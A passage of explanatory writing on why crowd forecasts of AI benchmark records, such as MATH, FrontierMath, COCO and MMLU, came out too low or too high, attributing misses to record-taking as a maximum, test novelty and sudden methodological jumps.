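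Forecasters may also guess too low because they picture a typical attempt, when the state of the art is the highest of many. If ten laboratories' scores were independent and normally distributed, the best would on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. But few laboratories set records on language tests. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt counted six record-setting language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. From that rate he estimated an 18% chance of none in the next year and a 31% chance of exactly one. With the same assumptions about scores, the best of two attempts would average only about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. Forecasters who extrapolate past records have also already allowed for the effect, because each record was itself a maximum.

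Sometimes a record also doesn't change. The tournament crowd's median forecast for the best score on Montezuma's Revenge in February 2023 was about 1.5 million points, but the record stayed at 43,791. Eligibility rules can also keep a record lower, as when the extra ten points from OpenAI's better method for MATH didn't count.

Question writers prefer new tests that AI systems still fail, which is where scores can most easily surprise forecasters. The errors fit this pattern. On the two tests where the best score started below 10%, MATH in 2021 and FrontierMath before o3, the median forecasts were too low by 1.9 and about 1.7 in log-odds. On tests that started at 19% or more, counting only forecasts with known medians and dates that have passed, the errors ranged from 1.03 too low on Cybench to 0.55 too high on SWE-bench Verified. As Evans pointed out about MATH, a low score on a new test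 mostly reflects how few people have tried it.

However, only two starting scores were below 10%. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also an unsolved problem, but it improved more slowly than the crowd expected. Novelty also doesn't explain why the tournament crowd's forecasts were too low on ImageNet and COCO, two image tests that researchers had been working on for years. Those errors were small in points, but the crowd's intervals were too narrow to contain the results.

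Sudden jumps from a single method are the most visible cause of the misses. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* observed that scores on other benchmarks often jumped and then rose more slowly. On one test the best score went from 67% to 86% in a month or two, then took four months to pass 90%. This pattern would make forecasts too low before a jump and too high after it, and both happened. The Metaculus crowd's forecast was 4.4 points too high on MATH in the year after Minerva, and the survey respondents who had seen o3 forecast too high a score on FrontierMath.

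Jumps can't explain every miss, because GPT-4's MMLU score came mainly from a larger model, not a new method. The tournament's largest misses also differed from Minerva. On COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, the record rose during 2021 without an obvious jump and still ended above the crowd's 80% interval for January 2022.
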